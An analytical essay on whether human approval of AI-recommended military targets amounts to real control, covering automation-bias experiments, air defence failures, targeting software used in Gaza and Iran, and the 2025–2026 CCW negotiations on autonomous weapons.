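The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, warns against "pretend human control". Her main example is CODE, an American programme in which one person supervises a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator draws a box for the drones to search, confirms what they have found and accepts their plan of attack, and so seems to have control at three points. But developers test such a system together with trained operators, and when the combination performs badly, they often change what the operators see or how they are trained until the operators reliably accept the right answer.

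Davidovic imagines software that recognises legitimate targets better than people do. During tests, staff keep distrusting it when the target is next to something that only looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the staff then correctly agree with the software. There are fewer mistakes in the tests, but the operator now contributes less. On the road in the earlier example, the object beside the troop carrier may be a real bus, and an operator using the improved screen might never see it.

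A person who approves an attack may also have little control over it when software prepares the whole case. Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend targets or actions but leave the decision to a person. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, the legal scholar Villar argues that some of these systems determine which features of the data matter without human direction, then present a finished target. Officers who see only the result, Villar argues, lack the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, so their authorisation is merely "nominal input". Villar does not object to software that displays information for people to assess. In practice, the two kinds of software are hard to separate, because any software that sorts through a large amount of intelligence has to leave most of it out.

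Even a careful officer can't correct for what the software has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which a system filters out competing possibilities and presents a single best target, so the officer never learns that there were alternatives. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, where the officer has the alternatives available but gives them too little weight.

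Davidovic sees no moral difference between picking one target and defining a group of targets if the information is equally good, so she would require a person to confirm each target only if this made the system safer or more accurate. Stop Killer Robots would disagree, because it thinks human decisions about killing matter in themselves. Davidovic's argument also relies heavily on the information being equally good, but a commander who decides in advance can't know about the bus.

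### Approval rates and errors caught

Armies might try to show that their officers are in control by reporting how many of the software's recommendations the officers reject. This figure can be misleading. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 50. A second reviewer doesn't look at the evidence and rejects 50 at random. Both reject 5% of the recommendations, but the second reviewer catches, on average, only 2.5 of the 50 wrong ones.

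| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 950 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 950 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Rejects 500 at random | 500 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The figures for the random reviewers are averages over many repetitions. In general, if a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and rejects a share *r* of the correct ones, the approval rate is

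1 − (0.05*c* + 0.95*r*).

The perfect reviewer has *c* = 1 and *r* = 0, while the one who rejects 50 at random has *c* = *r* = 0.05. Both have an approval rate of 0.95, so the approval rate does not measure control. The share of errors caught is a much better measure, but a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. A reviewer who adds any judgement must reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones.

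A reviewer who rejects half of the recommendations at random uses no judgement but looks far more independent than one who makes no mistakes. So the approval rate alone doesn't prove whether people are in control or rubber-stamping.

The share of errors that officers catch is hard to measure in war because someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, including those the officers rejected. Researchers can do this easily in experiments because they insert the errors themselves.

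### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The largest recent experiments are the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting and tested it with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

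In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he conducted with colleagues, in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed the difference. They found no automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

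This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence that they are in control. The comparison measures how much people trust two sources, and a person who distrusts software may still be unable to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. That person would block some bad strikes along with many good ones, like the reviewer who rejects 500 at random.

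*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring errors. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to check the taper of the wing and the shapes of its tip and the tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

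The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier pictures, on which people could check the answer for themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets would switch to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still undergoing tests. Trusting a well-tested adviser more seems sensible, but an army that exaggerates its testing can make its operators too trusting.

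Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' lower rate but do not claim to have proved it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice, because it appears to include many cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The researchers counted a person as following advice only if that person switched answers, and the cadets' 516 trials are close to the roughly 524 easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 × 5 × 4/9).

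The low rate of automation bias needs careful interpretation for a similar reason. A cadet who had already misidentified an aircraft and then received the same wrong answer from the AI made the error without switching. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an officer who reviews a list of targets usually starts from the software's answer and so has no earlier judgement to defend. The experiment also could not show whether people miss threats that a system fails to report.

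*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian test of software that labels objects on a screen. In 2024, military cadets watched short videos of a person approaching soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some videos were labelled correctly, some incorrectly and some not at all. Labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for labels to matter, so they tested another 27 cadets with blurred versions. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

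Even without the software's influence, the cadets did not do well. In one series of clear videos, the statistical model's estimated chance of a correct decision was about 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held a camera, which had an unusual shape. These estimates are for wrongly labelled videos, but correct labels didn't significantly improve decisions. If cadets ignore labels, they won't be misled by wrong ones, but a correct label also can't stop them from shooting someone with a camera. However, the samples were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. A related simulation led researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre to question the common assumption that people always give some weight to such advice.

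Earlier research gives more reason for concern. Kahn and colleagues build on Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment with 9,000 adults, in which automation bias varied with experience of AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer in the example of 1,000 recommendations would see nineteen correct targets for every wrong one and might well stop checking. Better software can therefore reduce errors while making people worse at catching those that remain.

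Together, these experiments make it implausible that approval is always a formality. But none measured how many mistaken targets officers catch after hours of reviewing recommendations in a real war.

### Operators of air defence systems

Armed forces have much longer experience with people who supervise air defences. Engineers began adding autonomous functions to these systems in the 1960s because people could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles aimed at ships. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) draws on research into such systems, including five failures: the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

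Bode finds that automation gave operators less to do but made their work harder. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then have to act immediately, without a clear idea of what is happening. They may misunderstand what a complex system is doing, and they often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise or stop an attack. On the French Crotale system, for example, software detects and tracks targets and selects a sensor, while the operator has a limited time to override its choice.

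According to Bode, these difficulties contributed to the five failures, and keeping a person in or on the loop does not guarantee good control. These cases support the defenders' countercharge better than the experiments do, because they involve weapons in military service. But researchers can't tell from five known failures how often operators make mistakes or prevent them. They would also need cases in which an operator correctly refused to fire.

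Some failures came from trusting a machine too little. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Human involvement made the result worse. Yet the case doesn't support leaving the decision to machines in general, because a crew with more time and a clearer display might have accepted the correct information.

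### What is known about Gaza and Iran

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the recommendations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Lavender had produced tens of thousands of names. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only confirming that the target was male, and one described himself as a rubber stamp. The officers reportedly knew that some of the identifications were wrong.

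Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers made decisions within seconds are probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* article, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. Both accounts rely on journalism, and neither gives the share of wrong recommendations that officers caught.

If the +972 account is accurate, those officers had hardly any control over errors. Checking that a target is male can reveal a mistake only when the target is a woman or a girl. It can't distinguish a fighter from a male neighbour, however long it takes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important decision was where to set the threshold, which commanders had decided in advance. A defender of distributed control could then say that the approving officer was never the main source of control. A critic could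 add that the commanders had accepted a known rate of error.

More is known about the software the United States used against Iran in 2026, but hardly anything is known about how people reviewed its results. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials confirm that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Defense One (2026) also lists generating targets and matching munitions to them among Maven's core functions. The news site The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

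The campaign struck 1,000 targets on its opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures quoted by the website Vision of Humanity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, as quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that built Maven, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed.

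The newsletter Tech Brew reports that critics have inferred from this speed that human oversight had become a rubber stamp. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the inference is uncertain because several officers can review different targets at the same time. If a hundred officers divided the work and took no breaks, each would have had ten targets and more than two hours for each. Twenty officers would have had 50 targets each and less than half an hour per target. Planners may also have approved some targets long before the war, since Ekelhof found that developing a target can take months. Nobody outside the armed forces can tell how thorough the reviews were without knowing how many reviewers there were, when they reviewed each target and what they saw.

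The bombing of a primary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed over 170 people, mostly students, shows how much the answer matters. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an investigation, still under way at the time, had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish that Maven recommended the school, or that an officer approved the strike without a proper check. Human Rights Watch reports that some critics blamed mistakes and civilian deaths in the campaign on excessive reliance on AI, but it doesn't make that claim itself.

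### Whether to strengthen approval

Critics can accept that approval is often weak and still reject the conclusion that it matters less than planning. If officers have too little time or information, an army can give them more. Human Rights Watch wants states to limit the speed and scale of military systems to what their users can mentally handle. It also rejects time pressure as an excuse for failing to take precautions when the army created that pressure itself.

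Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a recommendation properly and works an eight-hour shift. Five officers can check 240 recommendations in a day. An army that receives 1,000 a day would need twenty-one officers or have to leave most of the targets alone. Cutting each check to 2.4 minutes would let the five officers approve all 1,000, but their approval would lose its value because they could no longer check each recommendation properly. Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have adopted safeguards.

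More time isn't enough if officers still see only a finished recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations of the AI's advice made participants evaluate it more thoughtfully. An army could also record why officers reject targets, or have them form their own view before they see the software's answer, as the West Point cadets did. Designers and senior officers have to make these changes, so effective approval depends on control through design and institutions. Kahn and colleagues blame the people who write official procedures, rather than soldiers' bias, when those procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy justifies.

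Relying on a person's approval can also weaken control at earlier stages, because the late decision can become a reason to require less beforehand. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets. Policy-makers have examined such software less closely because they presume, wrongly in the memo's view, that it leaves human decision-making intact.

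Some weapons act too fast for any of these improvements to help. An operator with two seconds to stop a missile can't study the evidence, whatever the screen shows. Critics tend to accept supervised defensive guns in such cases. The munition on the road, though, could circle for another minute while an operator looked for a bus. Its designers would have to provide a reliable link and a usable picture, and the army would have to accept that some carriers might escape.

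Catching errors also does not limit how much force an army uses. Shereshevsky contrasts human targeting that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with software that finds fifty in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. In the earlier example, even the perfect reviewer approves 950 attacks. Somebody still has to decide whether to make that many, which is hard for an officer who judges them one at a time. Shereshevsky bases his concern on theory, not experiments, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

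## Whether governments have used the broader account to require less

If an officer's approval of an attack is often worth little, a government has a convenient reason to stop requiring it and cite its testing and legal reviews instead. Moyes feared that officials might gradually do this without meaning to, and Human Rights Watch feared that the wording some states preferred would let them do it openly. The CCW talks produced a fairly detailed record of what governments wrote and proposed.

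If the charge is right, successive drafts would weaken the duties on people who launch, supervise or can stop an attack, while keeping or strengthening the duties on design, testing and review. Governments might also cite the duties on design, testing and review when they refused the others. If both kinds of duty got weaker together, the likelier explanation would be that some governments want fewer international rules of any kind.

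The record is limited as evidence. The expert group works by consensus, so its drafts reflect what the most reluctant states would accept, which may be far from what most states wanted. The drafts were also not binding, as France and Portugal reminded the group in September 2026, so states that weakened the wording were resisting new duties rather than escaping existing ones.

### From the December text to the final report

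In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS listed measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. Most concern attacks. For example, a human should assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics, and states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. A separate list covers the rest of a weapon's life, including legal reviews, testing, training, and human judgement and control "across the lifecycle". The group added that states must take its prohibitions and measures into account in design and development as well as in use.

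The chair then revised the text several times. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists versions of 5 June, 7 July and 3 September before the final report, which the group adopted on the night of 4 September. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch described the July draft in their papers and statements. The chair explained the September draft to delegations, whose reactions are in the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so their substance is more reliable than their exact words.

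| Provision | Stage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to military objects | Engagement | In the December text, gone by July |
| "Human" before "control" | Engagement | Gone on 3 September, apparently for good |
| Factors to consider in exercising judgement and control | Engagement | Softened on 3 September by the words "as feasible" |
| Ethical considerations | Engagement | Gone from the final report |
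| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Design | New by July; explainability gone on 3 September, the rest gone from the final report |
| References to design and development | Design | Gone from the final report |
| Restraint in making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Institutional | Gone on 3 September |
| Legal reviews | Institutional | "Should" in December, "must" by September, but only as far as each state's existing obligations go |

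Of the losses at the engagement stage, the limit on targets is probably the most serious. The ICRC traces this limit to the May 2025 version and reads it as allowing only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, although the December wording was simply "military objects". Without the limit, a commander could send an autonomous weapon against a hotel that houses troops, subject only to the general rules.

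A speaker from Nottingham University noticed that the September draft no longer put "human" before "control", but this may matter less than it seems. The chair and Turkey later spoke of "control and human judgement", which suggests that the final report keeps this word order, though Human Rights Watch says the report affirms that compliance requires "human control and judgment". Stop Killer Robots told the meeting on 3 September that the draft still recognised control as something human beings exercise. A government could hardly use such a text to argue that software was in control.

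According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka objected to "as feasible" because a state could then claim that monitoring its weapons was not feasible in intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots shared this concern and also thought states might now treat the listed measures as optional. The duty of precautions already extends only to what is feasible, so the words may give commanders few new excuses under that duty. The words would matter more if a state used them to avoid measures it could easily have built into the weapon, such as a link to an operator.

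### Duties on design became weaker too

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped its references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states behind such changes. These deletions fit poorly with the simple version of the charge that governments have used the broader account to require less. A government that wanted good engineering to replace a later human decision would have had a reason to keep these words, because they would have helped it show that its engineering was good.

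The lost terms had practical meaning. The speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Traceability would mean keeping records that let people reconstruct what the weapon did, and explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs and behaviour. In the case of the hay truck, a duty of predictability might have made the army find out how the munition handled tall loads before sending it to a farming region.

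Some delegations resisted these terms for reasons unrelated to wanting less control. The chair said these delegations thought the terms were not agreed in IHL and had no shared meaning. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation said the difficulty was that the terms have separate technical meanings. It thought a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its effects comply with the law. On 3 September, the chair tried to save the paragraph by adding an explanation and dropping only explainability, but the report the group adopted omitted the other terms too.

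The text still includes design-stage control. When the chair presented the final report to the committee preparing the review conference, he said it contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. He added that these measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This requirement could cover much of what predictability would have covered, but it gives critics less to hold a state to.

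The text on legal review is the exception, because its verb became stronger. But Turkey, which has not joined the First Additional Protocol, said it could not accept wording taken from that treaty and asked for the words "as appropriate". The United States wanted to delete "must" so that the sentence would allow for states' different obligations. It also said it could not accept the paragraph on reviewing modifications. Russia apparently wanted to delete that paragraph as redundant. Brazil considered it absolutely central and recalled that the United States had once offered alternative wording for it. The paragraph would require lawyers to review the army's munition again if the army changed how the munition recognises troop carriers.

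States' positions also count against substitution. On the whole, the governments that wanted duties on design also wanted duties during attacks, while the main opponents of a fixed standard for attacks also resisted many of the duties on design. The December text called for human judgement and control across the lifecycle, and by the end of the March session more than 70 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By September 76 did, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties.

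The final days show how a few states could do this. On 3 September Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned against further deletions, and Norway said it would struggle to accept a weaker text. The group cut more anyway, and both countries let the report pass. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. This looks like ordinary bargaining under a consensus rule, in which states that want an agreement more have to concede more to get one.

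That explanation should not reassure defenders of distributed control. If people control weapons through design, a government that relies on this should be willing to accept duties that would let others check its designs. Few of the reluctant governments were willing to do so. They may still test and review their weapons carefully at home, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

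The United States went furthest in the March session, when it rejected "human control" in favour of "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations replied that this was not enough to protect civilians or uphold the law (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

After an attack, an investigator checking whether the weapon was under human control would ask whether anyone could in fact have shaped or stopped the strike, while one checking whether the commander used good faith judgement would ask whether the commander was honest. The commander who relied on the data sheet before the strike on the hay truck was honest. The American phrase also includes "care", which might have required that commander to ask for the full test results, but a careful commander could still launch a munition that nobody was able to call off.

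Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article published at West Point that gives its authors' views, finds three arguments in the American statements. The first is that IHL already demands human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, so it needs no new definition. The second is that a fixed standard could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. The third is that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, because commanders set the mission's parameters, operators monitor the weapon and intervene when required, and legal advisers review it before it reaches the field. The article adds that, on the American view, too much attention to technical control of machines can obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators.

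The last argument is the part of the American position closest to what the critics describe, because in it the United States cites planning and legal review as grounds for rejecting a standard of control. But it cites operators as well. The argument is also in some tension with the American objection to a paragraph on reviewing modified weapons. One could reconcile the two by saying that the United States is willing to conduct such reviews but does not want an obligation to other states to do so.

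Other governments accepted part of the American argument about the law. The United Kingdom acknowledged in 2025 that IHL does not itself require human control, but said people cannot comply with IHL unless they can make informed judgements about these weapons and control their effects, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Brazil replied that "context-appropriate" already lets the requirement vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission, which answers the American complaint about a single fixed threshold fairly well. Pakistan argued in March that it should not matter whether a phrase already appears in IHL, as long as the safeguards meet present challenges.

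The choice of words may also affect contracts. Shortly before the March session, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to relax terms that forbid the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Varella quotes the alleged wording, under which the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". A government that denies the law requires human control, and whose policy uses the word "judgement" instead, could read that clause as forbidding very little.

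### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in 2023. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the directive requires that the people in charge of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. It also requires rigorous verification and validation, realistic testing in relevant environments, and legal reviews.

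On this account, the directive covers autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, and it does not require anyone to approve an autonomous weapon's targets one by one. The word "appropriate" also leaves the level of judgement open. According to the article, the level varies with the system, the mission and even between functions of a single weapon, so a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city.

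The article's own illustration involves a semi-autonomous munition, so it tells us little about what the directive requires of a weapon that needs no authorisation. An American destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. The munition identifies and tracks the vessel and any boats around it, but an operator has to exercise judgement before authorising the engagement. The article also says that in practice commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system "when necessary". If the Pentagon applies the directive that way, it requires more during an attack than Wood does, but somebody still has to decide when intervention is necessary.

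The commander who sends the munition along ten kilometres of road could therefore comply with the directive by making one decision at launch, if the responsible officials considered this level of judgement appropriate for that weapon and place. They might well not, given the civilian traffic, but the directive's standard leaves that decision to them.

The directive sets firm requirements before a weapon is used and a flexible one during its use, the arrangement critics fear. But it does not show a government retreating from an earlier commitment, because the United States has all along asked less during an attack than its critics would like. The Pentagon first issued the directive the year before Article 36 began asking for meaningful human control, and by 2014 the ICRC was already quoting "appropriate" as the American standard.

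The March 2026 proposal may require less than that position did. An outsider can dispute whether a level of judgement was appropriate for a weapon by pointing to the weapon's speed or the number of civilians nearby, but would find it much harder to show that someone lacked good faith. American officials presented the new phrase as a better expression of the existing policy, and they may have meant nothing more by it. The article itself warns that, without stronger safeguards such as minimum review procedures and more explainable systems, the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive".

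### The Turkish and Russian statements

Turkey joined the consensus in September but first put its own understanding of the text on record. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law. The delegate added that they should not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

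This part of the statement rejects a demand for constant direct control, which hardly any critic makes. The measures that Human Rights Watch wanted to keep are largely limits set before launch. Turkey's denial of any new legal standard has larger consequences, because it means the paragraphs on control only describe what states are already obliged to do.

Turkey also said that the paragraph on changes to a mission, one of the measures for human control, does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier, including navigation and self-protection. Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could include firing at whatever threatens the weapon. Turkey would then be relying on an earlier authorisation to cover a use of force that nobody decided on at the time. This comes close to the substitution that critics describe, although Wood and other defenders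 of advance decisions hold the same view.

Turkey's reasons were mostly about sovereignty and industry. It does not want duties from a treaty it has not joined, and it has consistently opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also asked that the report not hinder legitimate research and development or oblige states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Such concerns may explain why some governments resisted duties on design even though they did not want badly designed weapons.

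Russia took another position at the preparatory committee in September. It called human control an important element in ensuring that these weapons comply with IHL, but said states should decide its specific forms and methods. It argued that international law already applies fully to such weapons, that nobody had offered convincing arguments for further preventive restrictions, and that the weapons could significantly reduce harm in war.

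Russia thus accepts the words that the United States refused, but offers no standard by which anyone else could judge whether control exists. A standard of "context-appropriate" control also leaves states a lot of freedom, but other states can at least ask whether an army limited where and for how long the weapon could operate, or whether anyone could deactivate it. If each state chooses the forms of control for itself, it can call almost any arrangement human control, including one in which nobody could have affected the attack.

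One Russian proposal fits the predicted pattern better than anything else in the record. On 3 September Russia asked the group to restore 2019 wording that requires states to consider the risk of civilian casualties, and precautions against it, when designing, developing, testing and deploying these weapons. States would consider other risks, such as unintended engagements and loss of control, "as appropriate". Along with this added text on design, Russia asked at the same meeting for softer language in the prohibitions on use.

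Even here the evidence is weak. Russia proposed adding the wording to a prohibition rather than replacing the prohibition with it, and noted that all states had already agreed to the wording. The softer language was "must not be used" instead of "it is prohibited to use", and Norway opposed the change but conceded that the two phrases mean more or less the same. Russia's proposal evidently failed, since Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains no references to design and development.

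### When a chosen group of targets takes a weapon out of the text

A less noticed passage bears more directly on the charge because it concerns which weapons the text covers. On 4 September the chair recorded how the group understood the phrase "specific group of targets" in its description of an autonomous weapon. The phrase means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves. It does not include a category of targets within which the system determines what to attack, and a weapon that works through such a category is still an autonomous weapon.

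The chair's explanation implies that a weapon sent against a specific group may fall outside the description, and so outside the paragraphs on control. When the commander orders the munition to strike any carrier of one model on the road, the target is a category, so the munition is covered. If reconnaissance had found a platoon of four carriers and the commander had sent the munition after those four, the munition might not be covered.

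Here a decision made during planning removes later duties, and the reason for it is defensible. Somebody did choose those four carriers, which is what critics mean when they ask for a decision about a particular attack. The distinction also prevents the most obvious evasion, in which a state writes a target profile and calls it a human choice. But when planners choose the platoon, they cannot know whether a bus will be beside it an hour later. A state that classed the munition as non-autonomous because people had chosen the target would still have the ordinary duty to take precautions, but the measures that the group drew up to help people meet that duty would not apply.

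### The mandate of November 2026

In November the treaty's members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

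The new talks could provide a better test of this charge than the old ones did. If the states that rejected a standard of human control now offer duties on testing and design as a reason to leave it out, they will be doing what Moyes and Human Rights Watch feared. So far, most of these states have opposed both the standard and the duties.

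## Tests for telling real shared control from control on paper

If the experts write human control into the new instrument, governments will need a way to tell whether a weapon is under human control. Researchers have proposed several tests, but most meant them to guide designers or negotiators, not to catch a state that cheats. It therefore helps to try each test on a case where a state would be tempted to cheat.

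Suppose an army places containers of loitering munitions along a border. Its engineers have tested the sensors for years in all seasons and narrowed the target profile until it hardly ever matches a civilian vehicle. Military lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A standing order from a headquarters fixes the area, the type of target and the number of strikes per day, and each container records everything its sensors detect. When a container detects a troop carrier, it launches a munition by itself. Nobody plans, launches or watches that flight, and nobody can call it back.

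This army has excellent control at the design stage, solid institutional control and no control at the engagement stage. Critics would call this nominal control. Wood would probably object too, because he wants use limited to short periods and the standing order may run for months. So a test that the containers can pass is too weak for both Wood and the critics.

### Four properties derived from tracking and tracing

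Nobody can directly observe whether a weapon tracks moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore turns the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that designers can work on. Its examples are self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants, so applying the properties to weapons takes some inference.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want every system to have an explicit moral operating domain. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. The moral operating domain would also specify what the system ought to do. A hammer, for example, can injure a person, but people ought to use it only on nails. Something must also keep the system inside the domain, such as geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area.

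For a munition, an assessor would need the written domain, results from tests within that domain, and a trial showing that the weapon stops at the boundary. A national test agency could check all this on a range. The munition that hit the hay truck would fail however well its domain was written, because nothing kept it in the desert the reviewer had approved it for.

A state could meet the requirement on paper by defining the domain as "lawful attacks on military objectives", which sounds strict but gives engineers no specific boundary to build into the weapon. It could also set limits that the weapon cannot detect. For example, a rule against striking near civilians does not restrain a munition that cannot recognise them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and will stay blurred, and they want people rather than the machine to decide when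 to depart from those limits.

People and machines also need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If a driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering. The planner in the hay truck case was similarly mistaken about the munition's error rate. Human factors specialists could test for compatibility by asking operators to predict what the weapon will do in a series of trials and comparing their predictions with what it does. Certificates of attendance from a training course would be evidence of control only on paper.

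The requirement on responsibility has a simple form, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from the engineer Flemisch and his co-authors:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, tools and time. A manager who has the last word on hiring but just signs off on the software's recommendations has authority without ability, and so does a supervisor with three seconds to study a blurred picture. To check whether responsibility, authority and ability match, an investigator would need the orders that define each person's powers, records of what appeared on their screens, and timings from exercises. The military's own inspectors could obtain these, but outsiders usually could not.

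The obvious way to cheat is to give an officer a formal veto. A less obvious way is for an army to give its operators no ability, authority or responsibility, which satisfies the formula because zero is not greater than zero. The formula protects people from unfair blame but does not ensure that anyone is in control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues avoid this result by also requiring that people be able to influence the system throughout its operation and bring it back into its domain. The containers do not meet this added requirement.

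The last property is an explicit link between what the machine does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should readily be able to identify the human decisions behind any outcome afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, and they want organisations to log every relevant decision about design, policy and use.

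The containers do well on the backward link, because their records lead to the headquarters that issued the standing order. The staff there may even have known they would answer for the strikes. So a complete record can trace a strike to people who knew nothing about it and could not have prevented it. A state that wanted to look accountable could invest heavily in record-keeping without changing anything else.

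Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the four properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, so a system that completely lacks one of them is not under such control. But each property is a matter of degree, and they don't say how much is enough in a given setting. The army could exploit this by arguing that authority over the containers is not *completely* missing, because headquarters may cancel the standing order tomorrow.

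### Functions, levels and a strict default

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from what control is for. They assign it three functions:

- It must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
- It must secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- It must ensure that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

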